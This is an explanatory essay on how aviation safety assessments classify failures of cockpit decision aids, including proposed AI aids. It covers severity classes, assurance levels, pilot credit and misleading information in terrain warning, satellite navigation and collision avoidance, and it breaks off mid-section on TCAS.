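# Classifying the failures of AI decision aids that pilots come to rely on

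## How does a hazard assessment set an assurance level?

A decision aid is a cockpit system that gives a pilot information, options or recommendations and leaves the action to the pilot. Pilots have used such systems for decades, including predictive windshear systems, which warn of a sudden change of wind ahead, and electronic checklists, which show the steps for dealing with an engine fire. Developers now propose decision aids built on artificial intelligence. *Safely Utilizing AI for Avionics and Pilot Operations* (Jaenicke, 2025), written for the avionics software company Green Hills Software, lists the continual search for suitable emergency landing areas among the functions AI could start with.

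Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that dangerous failures of its systems are rare enough. Engineers rank the ways each function can fail by how bad the result would be, and that ranking determines how rigorously the company must develop the function. Decision aids usually rank low because engineers expect the pilot to notice bad advice and ignore it. Critics of this practice argue that pilots can come to rely on an aid, meaning that they act on its output without a check good enough to catch an error. If such reliance is common, misleading advice could be as dangerous as a failure of the controls.

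### The rule and the standards around it

In the United States, the general safety rule for systems on large airliners ("transport category" airplanes) is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations. Its current text comes from *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) final rule that took effect on 26 September 2024 and brought the American wording closer to the European. Its main requirements are that a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure, a hazardous one must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote.

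The rule doesn't say how to show any of this. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that accompanies the rule, describes one acceptable way, and a manufacturer may propose another. The circular recognises two industry standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the surrounding development work, including checks that the requirements are right and that the finished design meets them. Both standards were first published in 1996, and the letters A and B mark revisions. Neither is law, and SAE International acknowledges that other processes "may be equally effective".

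Software has its own standard, DO-178C, from the standards organisation RTCA. Engineers use the three documents in sequence. They use ARP4761A to work out how bad each failure would be, then ARP4754B to turn that judgement into an assurance level for the function and pass it down to the hardware and software that perform it. DO-178C then sets out what the programmers must do at that level. In turn, programmers who add a requirement of their own must report it to the system and safety engineers in case it affects safety, according to the training firm Patmos Engineering's *ARP 4754A Introduction*, which covers the previous revision.

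### From a function to a severity class

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list how each function can fail and give every resulting failure condition a severity class. They do this before the design is firm and update the assessment as the design develops. The functions describe what the aircraft has to do, regardless of which equipment will do it. Drawing on an example in ARP4761, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* lists functions such as "control thrust", "control flight path" and "determine orientation".

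The engineers then ask how each function could go wrong. This can be simple even for a complex system. In the FAA's example, a predictive windshear system may have complex software and interfaces, but its potential failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear. Each is a candidate failure condition, meaning a state of the aircraft or the people in it that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to.

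The engineers next assess the effect on the aircraft, the flight crew, the passengers and cabin crew, and, where relevant, people on the ground. They take account of flight phase, weather and anything else that would make the effect worse. Losing an instrument, for example, is more serious in cloud, where the pilot cannot look out of the window instead. They also consider whatever would reduce the effect, such as a second system that does a similar job or the crew's ability to recognise and correct the failure. The reduction in severity that a manufacturer claims on the basis of the crew's ability to do this is called pilot credit. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) write in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that current safety assurance relies on the transfer of authority from an automated function to a human.

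After the engineers write down the effects of a failure, they assign it one of five classes. The class sets a probability target and, through ARP4754B, an assurance level from A to E.

| Severity class | Effect | Probability term | Target, average per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
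| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins or capabilities; crew too distressed or overloaded to be reliable; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins or capabilities; significantly more work for the crew, or less efficient work; distress and possibly injuries among passengers or cabin crew | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
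| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or capabilities; slightly more work, well within the crew's abilities; some discomfort in the cabin | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | At most inconvenience | None | None | E |

"Multiple" deaths means two or more, and a condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is normally classed as catastrophic too. Major and hazardous failures differ partly in their effect on the crew. A major failure makes the pilots busier and less efficient, while a hazardous one means they can't be relied on to do their tasks "accurately or completely". For minor conditions, the FAA gives the figure only for reference and asks for no calculation.

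A failure's class depends on its effect, regardless of whether regulations require the equipment. The FAA notes that failures of position lights, which are required, may be no worse than minor, while failures of autoflight systems, which are not required, can be catastrophic.

Engineers classify failure conditions by judgement. The FAA calls the identification and classification of these conditions "necessarily qualitative" and says that it takes experienced engineers to do it completely. Where the effects are complex, the manufacturer may need a simulator or other tests to confirm the class. Several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic together, so the engineers must look across systems as well as within them.

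### Where one in a billion comes from

The probability targets are averages over the whole life of a fleet. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about nine times, and one at 10⁻⁹ would occur 0.09 times on average. These numbers agree with the rule's verbal definitions, under which an extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type, and engineers do not expect an extremely improbable one to occur at all.

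The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. Systems, it reasoned, should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷. Adding up every hazard to check that total turned out to be impractical. The authority assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions of this kind, and shared the allowance out equally:

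10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The figure of one hundred was chosen for convenience. The FAA has kept the resulting values because, combined with fail-safe design, they have produced acceptable safety in service. It cautions that they are not accident-rate goals. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Loss, wrong output and silence

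Engineers treat a function that stops and one that keeps running with wrong output as separate failure conditions because they leave the crew in different situations. When a display goes dark, the pilot knows what is missing and turns to another instrument. If the display instead shows a wrong value that looks right, the pilot keeps flying by it, and each correction may make the situation worse. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, a 2008 talk at an FAA software conference, criticized the version of ARP4754 then in use for drawing this distinction only "between the lines" of a table.

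An error that the crew isn't warned about usually ranks as more severe, because every remedy in the cockpit, from switching instruments to handing control to the other pilot, requires someone to notice the error first. The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), an advisory circular on electronic cockpit displays, separates wrong data that the system flags or the crew can easily spot from wrong data that the crew can hardly detect and takes to be correct. The second kind is misleading information, which is wrong but presented as valid without a warning. How far wrong it must be to count as hazardously misleading depends on the standard for the equipment.

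Designers can add a monitor that detects a wrong figure, so that the display can remove it or put an X through it. The crew then loses the instrument instead of being misled by it. The FAA recommends such monitoring for primary flight information.

The probability calculation must also account for latent failures, which nobody detects and no system announces when they occur. One example is a backup that failed three flights ago. A latent failure may have no effect until another failure makes the crew turn to the backup. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. Where a catastrophic condition takes two failures, and one of them could stay hidden for more than a flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present may not exceed one in a thousand. At that limit, the second failure must be no more frequent than about 10⁻⁶ per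 flight hour, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, which it classifies as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

### A worked example: the attitude displays

An aircraft's attitude is its pitch and roll relative to the horizon. In this example, each pilot has a primary attitude display, and a separate standby instrument serves as a backup and provides a third reading when the two displays disagree. In cloud, where pilots can't see the horizon, they depend on these instruments to keep the aircraft upright. The FAA lists typical classes for failures of these instruments, based on aircraft it has already certified. Each design still needs its own assessment, and the FAA must agree to the manufacturer's classes in each case.

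The circular has no entry for a single primary display going blank, but it rates the loss of all primary attitude displays as major to hazardous. Losing one can be no worse than that, since the other pilot's display and the standby still work. How severe it is within that limit depends on when the display fails. The FAA mentions takeoff as a phase in which engineers should consider whether the crew can control the aircraft after losing the displays on one side.

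Now suppose the display stays lit and shows level wings while the aircraft is banking. This is hazardous because the pilot on that side may follow the false picture before anyone compares instruments. The crew can still recover, because the other pilot's display will differ and they can use the standby to tell which is right. If the standby has also failed, the same wrong display becomes catastrophic because the crew may be unable to tell which display is correct.

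If both primary displays are wrong, the condition is classed as catastrophic even though the standby works. The circular does not explain why, but when both displays show the same false attitude, comparing them does not reveal the error, and the one correct instrument looks like the faulty one. If both primary displays are blank instead, the condition is classed as major to hazardous. The pilots have one good instrument left in either case, but they may not realize that the primary displays have failed unless the screens are blank. That difference raises the class by one or two steps. Moving from hazardous to catastrophic makes the probability target a hundred times stricter and raises the assurance level from B to A.

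The display function as a whole takes its level from its worst failure condition, so it starts at level A. The same principle applies to shared software. The FAA wants the program that manages windows on a display to match the highest level of anything shown in them. ARP4754 offers options for giving individual parts lower levels when several independent parts would have to go wrong together.

The FAA sometimes ranks wrong output and loss of output as equally severe. Both are major for vertical speed, for sideways slip, and for the required indications of a single engine. When more than one engine is affected, however, losing those indications is hazardous and misleading indications are catastrophic. This is because if the instruments show more thrust than the engines are producing on takeoff, the aircraft can run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle. The FAA notes that it has debated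 and upheld this classification numerous times.

The circular also classifies the display of misleading crew procedures, a failure that bears directly on decision aids. It ranks this failure anywhere from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. As the FAA applies it, the method can therefore put a failure in the highest class even when the system only displays information and the pilot has to carry out the instructions.

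### What the letter demands

A severity class sets both a probability target and an assurance level, which people often confuse. The probability target covers random failures, such as those of a sensor or a power supply. The assurance level covers mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Software does not wear out, but a coding error is present in every copy from the first day and does damage whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

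Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing everything it can do. The FAA notes that for complex or integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. The letter determines how much of this work they must do. For example, DO-178C sets more objectives for level A software than for level D.

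In 2016 and 2017, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and manufacturers argued over whether these letters should be safety objectives. In its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), EASA explained that, for development errors, it translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. It had proposed guidance that would have made that level a safety objective, but withdrew the proposal after Airbus rejected it as "brand new" and other companies also objected. Boeing worried that readers of the draft might infer a link between the probability of a failure and the assurance level, a confusion that the 2008 conference talk had already described as frequent.

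Syiad Al-Duri, an individual commenter in the same consultation, gave the clearest reason for keeping assurance levels separate from failure probabilities. He wrote that assigning a level is not meant to prevent failures or make them less probable. A random failure typically affects one unit at a time, but a development error can be present in several identical units and defeat the redundancy between them, so a catastrophic condition can arise even though nothing has broken. "Level B" therefore refers to how thoroughly the developers had to look for their own mistakes. It does not mean that the software fails once in ten million hours, and nobody measures such a rate to assign the level. If a function is ranked too low, its developers search less thoroughly for mistakes before it reaches the cockpit.

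### A second scale: EASA's AI levels

EASA also uses the word "level" in a concept paper on machine learning, where it groups AI systems by how work is divided between human and machine. Level 1 assists the human, Level 2 teams with the human, and Level 3 is advanced automation. Jaenicke plots this scale and the assurance levels on separate axes. A Level 1 system could in principle need any assurance level from A to E, because the letter depends on what happens if the system fails, not on who does the work.

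## Why do advisory functions receive low assurance levels?

Engineers assign a function's assurance level based on the estimated effect of its failure. A function does not get a lower level just because it only advises, but engineers may rate its failure as less severe if they count on the pilot to catch the error.

Suppose a manufacturer develops a diversion aid for an airliner with two pilots. When the crew cannot land at the planned destination, the aid uses the fuel on board, recent weather reports and a database of runways to recommend another airfield. It also shows how much fuel will be left on landing. It cannot steer the aircraft or change the route, so the pilots decide where to go and fly there themselves.

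A storm closes the destination. The aircraft has 3,800 kg of fuel and burns 50 kg a minute. The aid recommends an airfield that it calculates is 40 minutes away, where the aircraft would land with 1,800 kg, enough for another 36 minutes. But the aid has used an old wind forecast, and the flight takes 50 minutes against the real headwind. That leaves 1,300 kg, or 26 minutes, which is less than the 30-minute reserve that this airline requires. The weather report is old too, and fog has since covered the airfield.

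The assurance level depends on what the engineers assume the pilots will do with the same wrong recommendation. If the pilots check the wind and the weather, they notice the problem and go somewhere else. The FAA gives routine flight plan changes as an example of the slight extra work in a minor failure condition, so the engineers could class the failure as minor and develop the aid to level D. If the pilots follow the recommendation, they arrive over a fogbound airfield with little fuel to go elsewhere. That is at least a large reduction in safety margins, so the failure is hazardous and the aid needs level B. If the aircraft could crash as a result, the failure is catastrophic and the aid needs level A.

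### What regulators let manufacturers assume

American and European regulators both accept pilot credit, on nearly identical conditions. The FAA gives its conditions in its circular on system design, and EASA gives its own in AMC 25.1309, which appears alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* in its specifications for large aeroplanes. A manufacturer may claim credit if the crew can overcome the failure without neglecting other safety tasks and "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength". The claim should agree with experience in service and with acceptable human factors evaluations, which examine how people perform with the equipment. The manufacturer should also describe the crew's action in the flight manual, although EASA makes an exception for actions that are normal airmanship.

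Where compliance depends on the crew's response, the manufacturer should verify that the system gives the indication meant to alert the crew, that the crew will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of acting correctly and in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists assess this together, and in complex cases they may need a simulator or flight test to confirm it.

If the specialists think that the crew can recognise the indication and that the workload is not excessive, the corrective action "can be considered to be satisfactorily accomplished". EASA writes of "full credit" for reasonable tasks. Nobody calculates how often a crew will fail to respond, because neither agency considers such figures feasible. This part of the analysis therefore gives either full credit or none, so a crew that would catch nine errors in ten counts the same as one that would catch all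 ten, if the specialists find the task reasonable.

These conditions suit failures that come with a warning. When a fire alarm sounds, engineers can assess whether the crew will hear it and how they will respond. The diversion aid gives no alarm when its wind forecast is out of date, so the crew can detect the error only by comparing the recommendation with something else. The FAA lets manufacturers assume that crews will discover "obvious failures" in normal operation. That would cover a recommendation to land on another continent, but probably not a ten-minute error in flight time. Under the current guidance, a strict assessor could therefore refuse to give credit for pilots catching errors that look plausible.

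The FAA's guidance also helps such an assessor more than EASA's does. When a manufacturer relies on the crew to reduce the effect of a failure, the FAA wants it to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. EASA mentions the consequences of a missed action in its advice on verifying the crew's response, but not where it explains how to classify failures. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design, and it tells manufacturers to consider the effects of overreliance on flight crews, by which it means designers relying on pilots rather than pilots relying on an aid. Both could happen with the diversion aid if its designers expect pilots to catch its errors while the pilots assume the designers have already removed them.

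### The objection, step by step

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The severity class of a failure depends on its effect.
2. Engineers estimate the effect of wrong advice on the assumption that the pilot checks it.
3. Pilots stop checking advice that is useful and mostly correct.
4. The class that engineers assign to wrong advice is therefore too low.

The first premise restates the regulators' method. The second describes a practice that regulators permit but do not require. A manufacturer may instead assume that the crew will follow the advice, and the FAA seems to assume this when it rates misleading crew procedures as high as catastrophic. Outsiders can't easily find out how often manufacturers claim pilot credit for decision aids, because safety assessments often contain proprietary data. The rules for particular kinds of equipment and the few classifications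 that developers have published give some indication.

The claim that pilots stop checking is about human behaviour, so it needs evidence from experiments and accidents. The failure classification also depends on the subject of the advice. Even if pilots blindly follow a bad recommendation about cabin temperature, the class should stay low.

Pilots would not have to stop checking altogether for the objection to succeed. Suppose crews need the diversion aid once in 1,000 flight hours, and one recommendation in 100 is dangerously wrong. They then receive dangerous advice at a rate of

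10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

If following that advice is hazardous, the target is 10⁻⁷, so crews may follow no more than one dangerous recommendation in 100. If following it is catastrophic, the target is 10⁻⁹, and they may follow no more than one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and the FAA does not consider this kind of calculation feasible for crew errors, but they give a sense of scale. Pilots who caught 90% of wrong recommendations would be conscientious by most standards, but they would still miss ten times too many to meet the hazardous target. The most important evidence is therefore how often pilots miss wrong advice, even where they usually catch it.

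### Does anyone test the assumption?

In a 2018 study for NASA, Alves and colleagues, engineers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, criticized a closely related assumption. They observed that engineers implicitly assume it is safe to hand control back to the pilot when automation such as an autopilot makes an error, behaves unexpectedly or gives up. They said that functional hazard assessments and the system safety assessments that follow them mostly do not address this. They cited Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot had disconnected, as a sign that handing back control may be less simple in a modern cockpit. Their criticism was a general observation about the industry, and they did not cite a survey of assessments.

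The criticism concerns control, so it applies only partly to advice. A pilot using a decision aid is already in control, which should make it easier to correct a mistake. But the crew may not notice a wrong recommendation, whereas they know they have to act when an autopilot disconnects. Alves and colleagues also found regulatory guidance on interaction between crews and machines quite limited, because that interaction has mostly meant entering commands, setting autopilot modes and reading displays. Using an aid that recommends a course of action requires a different kind of judgement.

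Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, made assumptions about pilots a political issue. Congress told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them, and the agency did so in its 2024 circular. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents. Assumptions about flight crews were one of the review's main topics, and the association knew of no industry guidance on how to assess crew errors (GAMA, 2023). Its working group then wrote that guidance, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024).

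In GAMA's method, analysts identify an error that a crew might make and rate its severity without any safeguards. They then list the safeguards that would prevent the error or reduce its effects, and rate it again. For the diversion aid, the error would be accepting a wrong recommendation. It might be rated hazardous at first, then minor once analysts account for a display of the weather report's age or a procedure for checking the wind. The difference between the two ratings would show how much the manufacturer was relying on each safeguard, which a single severity class does not show. GAMA offers the method as a resource, not a requirement. It also warns that crew errors may be too rare to appear in tests, and that a test designed to provoke one may prime the pilots and affect the result.

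If the acceptability of a failure condition depends on an assumption that nobody can validate, the FAA says the manufacturer should build extra caution into the analysis or the design. The manufacturer may be able to relax it later with data from service. For a new kind of decision aid, one cautious approach would be to assume, until experience shows otherwise, that the crew will follow wrong advice, and to classify the failure accordingly.

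### Flight bags, optional equipment and Air Sight

Pilots already use many decision aids on electronic flight bags, which are tablets or similar devices that replace paper charts and manuals. The FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) limits these devices to applications whose failure would have a minor effect or none. The FAA's earlier *AC 120-76D* (2017) put this limit more firmly, using "must" where the current text uses "should". Failure of a Type A application has no safety effect, while failure of a Type B application can have a minor one. Type B applications may replace paper documents that the aircraft has to carry, but neither type may replace installed equipment that the regulations require.

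An application must fall within this limit to qualify. The developer of a new kind of application should submit a functional hazard assessment so that the FAA can agree to its classification. The agency also wants someone to evaluate the possible effects of undetected errors in each application, which is sensible because wrong take-off data has contributed to accidents. The classification matters a great deal to developers, because an application that qualifies has no certification requirements for installation as part of the aircraft's design, while one rated major does not qualify. Developers therefore have a reason to claim as much pilot credit as the agency will accept.

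Europe has the same ceiling. EASA's *AMC 20-25A Airworthiness considerations for Electronic Flight Bags (EFBs)* covers the equipment and refers readers to the EU's air operations regulation for approval of the applications. The *EFB approval checklist* (2025) from North Macedonia's CAA reproduces the definitions, under which the "malfunction or misuse" of a type A application has no safety effect and that of a type B application has a minor effect at most. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.GEN.MPA.141(b) Use of electronic flight bags (EFBs)* explains how to apply these definitions in the UK. It defines misuse as design-related human errors that can reasonably be expected in service, and it requires the assessment to cover wrong outputs that nobody detects. If a design encourages pilots to accept bad advice, the developer would arguably have to count that as misuse. However, the developer may also count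 crew procedures and training as mitigation, so the assessment can still take credit for the pilot.

The UK CAA prohibits some applications whatever their class, including those whose information the crew uses tactically to control the aircraft's path around bad weather, obstacles or traffic. If an application displays a function that the certified aircraft already has, and the crew uses it in the same way, its failures cannot receive a lower class than they have in the aircraft. The developer of the diversion aid might argue that choosing an airfield is planning and not tactical use. If the regulator agreed, the aid could run on a tablet as a type B application, provided that the effect of a wrong recommendation was no worse than minor, which would again depend on the pilots checking it.

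A safety aid built into an airliner needs the same assessment whether the airline chooses to add it or is required to carry it. The FAA is more lenient with small aircraft and helicopters, for which it adopted a policy in 2016 to ease the approval of "non-required safety enhancing equipment".

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes Air Sight, an image-recognition system for reconnaissance and surveillance aircraft that identifies military and civilian vehicles in real time to give pilots and operators a better picture of their surroundings. The researchers assign it assurance level D, and level 2A on the AI scale of EASA, which separately limits how critical an AI function may be. They justify the low assurance level mainly on the grounds that Air Sight is "not directly involved in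 flight-critical operations", although they accept that its output may influence tactical decisions. They do not trace what would happen if the system labelled a civilian vehicle as military and the crew acted on that label.

Sridhar and colleagues were demonstrating a certification process for low-criticality systems, so they started from level D rather than deriving it from a hazard assessment. Their account still shows what a low level permits. The training images lacked some lighting and weather details, and the researchers considered level D flexible enough to allow for such gaps. In testing, the system performed worse with noisy images and in varying conditions. Usability scores were low because people had difficulty interpreting its decisions in complex, fast-changing scenes, which are probably where a crew would find it hardest to check the system.

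### The case for low levels

A decision aid is rarely the pilots' only source of information, and a working alternative can lower the severity of a failure. A crew with the diversion aid could also consult the flight computer's fuel prediction, ask air traffic control for the latest weather or call the airline's dispatcher. Some advisory systems exist only as a cross-check. EASA's *AMC 25-1 On-board weight and balance systems* (2020) covers equipment that measures the aircraft's weight so that the crew can verify the figures prepared for departure. If the equipment is wrong, its reading will normally differ from those figures, which gives the crew a reason to recheck.

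This protection depends on the sources being independent. If the diversion aid and the flight computer use the same old wind forecast, they will agree and both be wrong. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so an assessor should not accept the flight computer as a safeguard when it shares the aid's forecast. The crew also has to know what to do when the sources disagree. EASA asks manufacturers to describe what the crew should conclude and do when one display conflicts with other information in the cockpit.

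Pilots also have the legal authority to reject advice. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. Unlike a control failure, a wrong recommendation has no effect until a pilot acts on it, and during a diversion the pilot may have several minutes to reconsider. Legal responsibility gives the pilot a strong motive to check the recommendation, but the pilot can't check it against a weather report that is missing. The regulators' conditions for pilot credit concern whether the crew can detect the error and respond in time, not who is legally responsible.

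Finally, a cheap aid may prevent more accidents than it causes. Suppose crews without the diversion aid choose a dangerous airfield in 1 of every 50 diversions, while the aid recommends a dangerous airfield in 1 of every 100. Even if crews followed the aid blindly, dangerous diversions would fall by half. Development to level B might reduce the aid's errors further, but it could make the aid so expensive that few airlines bought it. EASA accepts this kind of trade-off for workload, where the safety benefit of a new display can justify the extra time pilots spend looking at it.

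This is a good argument for letting airlines use the aid, and it holds even if pilots never check the advice, but it does not make a wrong recommendation a minor failure. Neither agency tells engineers to subtract the accidents a function prevents when they assign a severity class. A regulator convinced by the argument could approve the aid at level D as an open exception and leave the hazardous rating visible.

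## When is information hazardously misleading?

Some errors in advice are too small to matter. If the diversion aid predicts a landing with 1,800 kg of fuel and the aircraft lands with 1,790 kg, the advice was wrong but nobody was in danger. Engineers have to decide how large an error must be to make advice dangerous before they can classify or test for dangerous advice. Terrain warning, satellite navigation and collision avoidance equipment already have criteria for this.

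### Terrain warning

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) helps prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which pilots fly a working aircraft into ground, water or an obstacle. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map and gives a spoken caution or a more urgent warning if it predicts too little clearance. For an airliner flying level en route, the threshold is 700 feet. Airlines need Class A equipment, which includes a terrain display. Many smaller turbine aircraft need at least the simpler Class B, and owners of other small aircraft can choose to fit Class C.

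The FAA's technical standard order *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (TSO-C151c, 2012), which sets minimum requirements for this equipment, defines hazardously misleading information as "an incorrect depiction of the terrain threat relative to the airplane" while an alert is active. The definition excludes errors in the source data. If an alert sounds for a ridge straight ahead, but a computer fault makes the display show the ridge off to the left, the display is hazardously misleading. If the alert never sounds, the FAA classifies the failure separately, as an unannounced loss of function. The definition doesn't specify how far out of place the ridge must appear.

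The FAA classes both failures as major, along with false terrain warnings. "Hazardously" therefore means that an error could create danger, not that it belongs to the hazardous severity class. Engineers still have to work out how severe the effect would be.

The wording has changed over four versions of the order. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1999) announced TSO-C151a, which clarified and corrected the original. According to the FAA's *Installation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS) Approved for Part 23* (2000), a circular on small aeroplanes, that version already classified hazardously misleading information as major, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the TAWS computer. TSO-C151b, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2002), added Class C and let manufacturers ignore false inputs, such as a wrong altitude or wrong terrain data, when meeting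 the classification. TSO-C151d, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), dropped the word "hazardously" and lowered the classification for Class C.

| Version | Term | Class A and B equipment | Class C equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSO-C151a (1999) | Hazardously misleading information | Major | Did not yet exist |
| TSO-C151b (2002) | Hazardously misleading information | Major | Major |
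| TSO-C151c (2012) | Hazardously misleading information | Major | Major |
| TSO-C151d (2017) | Misleading information | Major | Minor |

Europe made a similar change. Manufacturers there originally had to show that hazardously misleading information was "improbable", meaning a probability below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. EASA's *CS-ETSO Amendment 2 Change Information* records that this test was replaced with the word "major", which appears in *ETSO-C151b* (2007).

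Read literally, the 2017 American wording classes any misleading terrain information on an airliner as major, however slight the error. The change probably made little practical difference. *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.040 Integrity*, in EASA's current European installation rules, also uses only the term "misleading information", but defines it in nearly the same words the FAA had used for hazardously misleading information.

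The lower class for Class C equipment is harder to explain. Flying into a hill is as deadly in a small aircraft as in an airliner, so a milder crash can't explain the difference. The FAA gives no reason in the order. One possibility is that pilots of small aircraft often fly by sight and can see the hill, as the FAA assumed when it set Class C clearances in 2012. Another is that owners choose whether to buy this equipment, and the FAA may have accepted a lower class to make it cheaper to develop so that more of them would buy it.

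### Why is terrain warning only major?

Before 1975, airlines worldwide lost about eight jets a year to controlled flight into terrain, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning* (2000). The agency credits the first generation of ground proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in accidents. A major rating, and the level C software that goes with it, can seem low for equipment with that record.

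The most likely explanation is that regulators see terrain warning as a backup. The crew should already know where the ground is from charts, navigation instruments and air traffic control, so a faulty warning system does harm only if they have also made a mistake. Neither the FAA nor EASA gives this reason, but both limit the use of the equipment in ways consistent with it. The FAA describes the terrain display as "primarily a strategic planning tool" and tells crews to respond to an alert with the proper procedure before they consult the display. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.001 Applicability* warns that its requirements are not suitable for equipment used to navigate or to make up for a failed navigation system. The avionics manufacturer Garmin likewise tells pilots that the warnings are "advisory in nature only" in *6.8 TAWS-B*, a section of a product manual.

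A rough calculation shows how much depends on those limits. The FAA allows an installed system to show hazardously misleading information up to 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour. If each fault lasts an hour before someone notices it, the chance that the display is wrong at any given moment is about one in 10,000. Suppose crews stray towards high ground once in 100,000 flight hours. The two problems then coincide at a rate of

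10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

which meets the target for a catastrophic failure condition. Now suppose that pilots trust the display enough to pick their way through valleys with it, and that they depend on it to avoid high ground once in every 1,000 flight hours. The rate becomes

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour,

a hundred times too high, although the equipment is no less reliable than before. The figures for how often crews stray or depend on the display are invented. The major rating is reasonable if pilots use terrain warning as a backup, and too low if they navigate by it. A notice in the manual helps only as far as pilots obey it.

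### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has a more exact definition. In an LPV-200 approach, satellite signals guide an aircraft down to 200 feet above the ground, where the pilots must see the runway or its lights to continue. GPS alone is not dependable enough for this, so ground stations at known positions measure the errors in the GPS signals, and a separate satellite broadcasts corrections and warnings to the aircraft.

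The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) bases its requirements for this approach on four quantities. The horizontal limit in the table below comes from the navigation magazine Coordinates.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for LPV-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | Largest position error allowed without a warning | 40 m horizontally, 35 m vertically |
| Protection level | Receiver's calculated bound on its own error | Changes with the satellites in view and the quality of their signals |
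| Time to alert | Longest allowed delay between an error passing the limit and the warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | Allowed probability that an error exceeds the limit without a timely warning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million |

The receiver can't measure its true error, because that would require the aircraft's true position. It calculates a protection level, which the true error should almost never exceed, and compares that with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher than the limit, the receiver warns the crew that it can't support the approach, even if the position is accurate. The dangerous case is when the protection level is below the limit but the true error is above it.

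Four examples with the vertical limit of 35 m show the possible results:

| Protection level | True error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 m | Good guidance |
| 50 m | 8 m | Receiver withdraws guidance that was in fact good |
| 20 m | 28 m | Misleading, but within the alert limit |
| 20 m | 45 m | Hazardously misleading if no warning arrives in time |

In the last case, an aircraft might be 2 km from the runway on a standard three-degree descent. It should cross the start of the runway at a height of 15 m, so it should now be about 120 m up. The guidance is wrong by 45 m, and the aircraft is at only 75 m. The pilots see a centred needle, which indicates that they are on the correct path. The receiver gives no warning because its protection level of 20 m is well below the limit.

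At 70 metres per second, the aircraft travels 420 m in six seconds and descends another 22 m. If a ground station detects the fault and the warning reaches the cockpit within that time, the system has met its requirement. If the warning comes later or not at all, the guidance is hazardously misleading. The pilots might still notice that their pressure altimeter reads too low for their distance from the runway. That could save the aircraft, but the guidance would still count as hazardously misleading.

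In a study of future satellite navigation, the FAA listed the probability of hazardously misleading information first among the performance requirements for LPV-200, ahead of false alerts and accuracy.

### Collision avoidance

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report their altitude. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for that aircraft. If the threat continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* lists a traffic advisory as a caution and a resolution advisory as a warning, the same level as an instruction to pull up from terrain.

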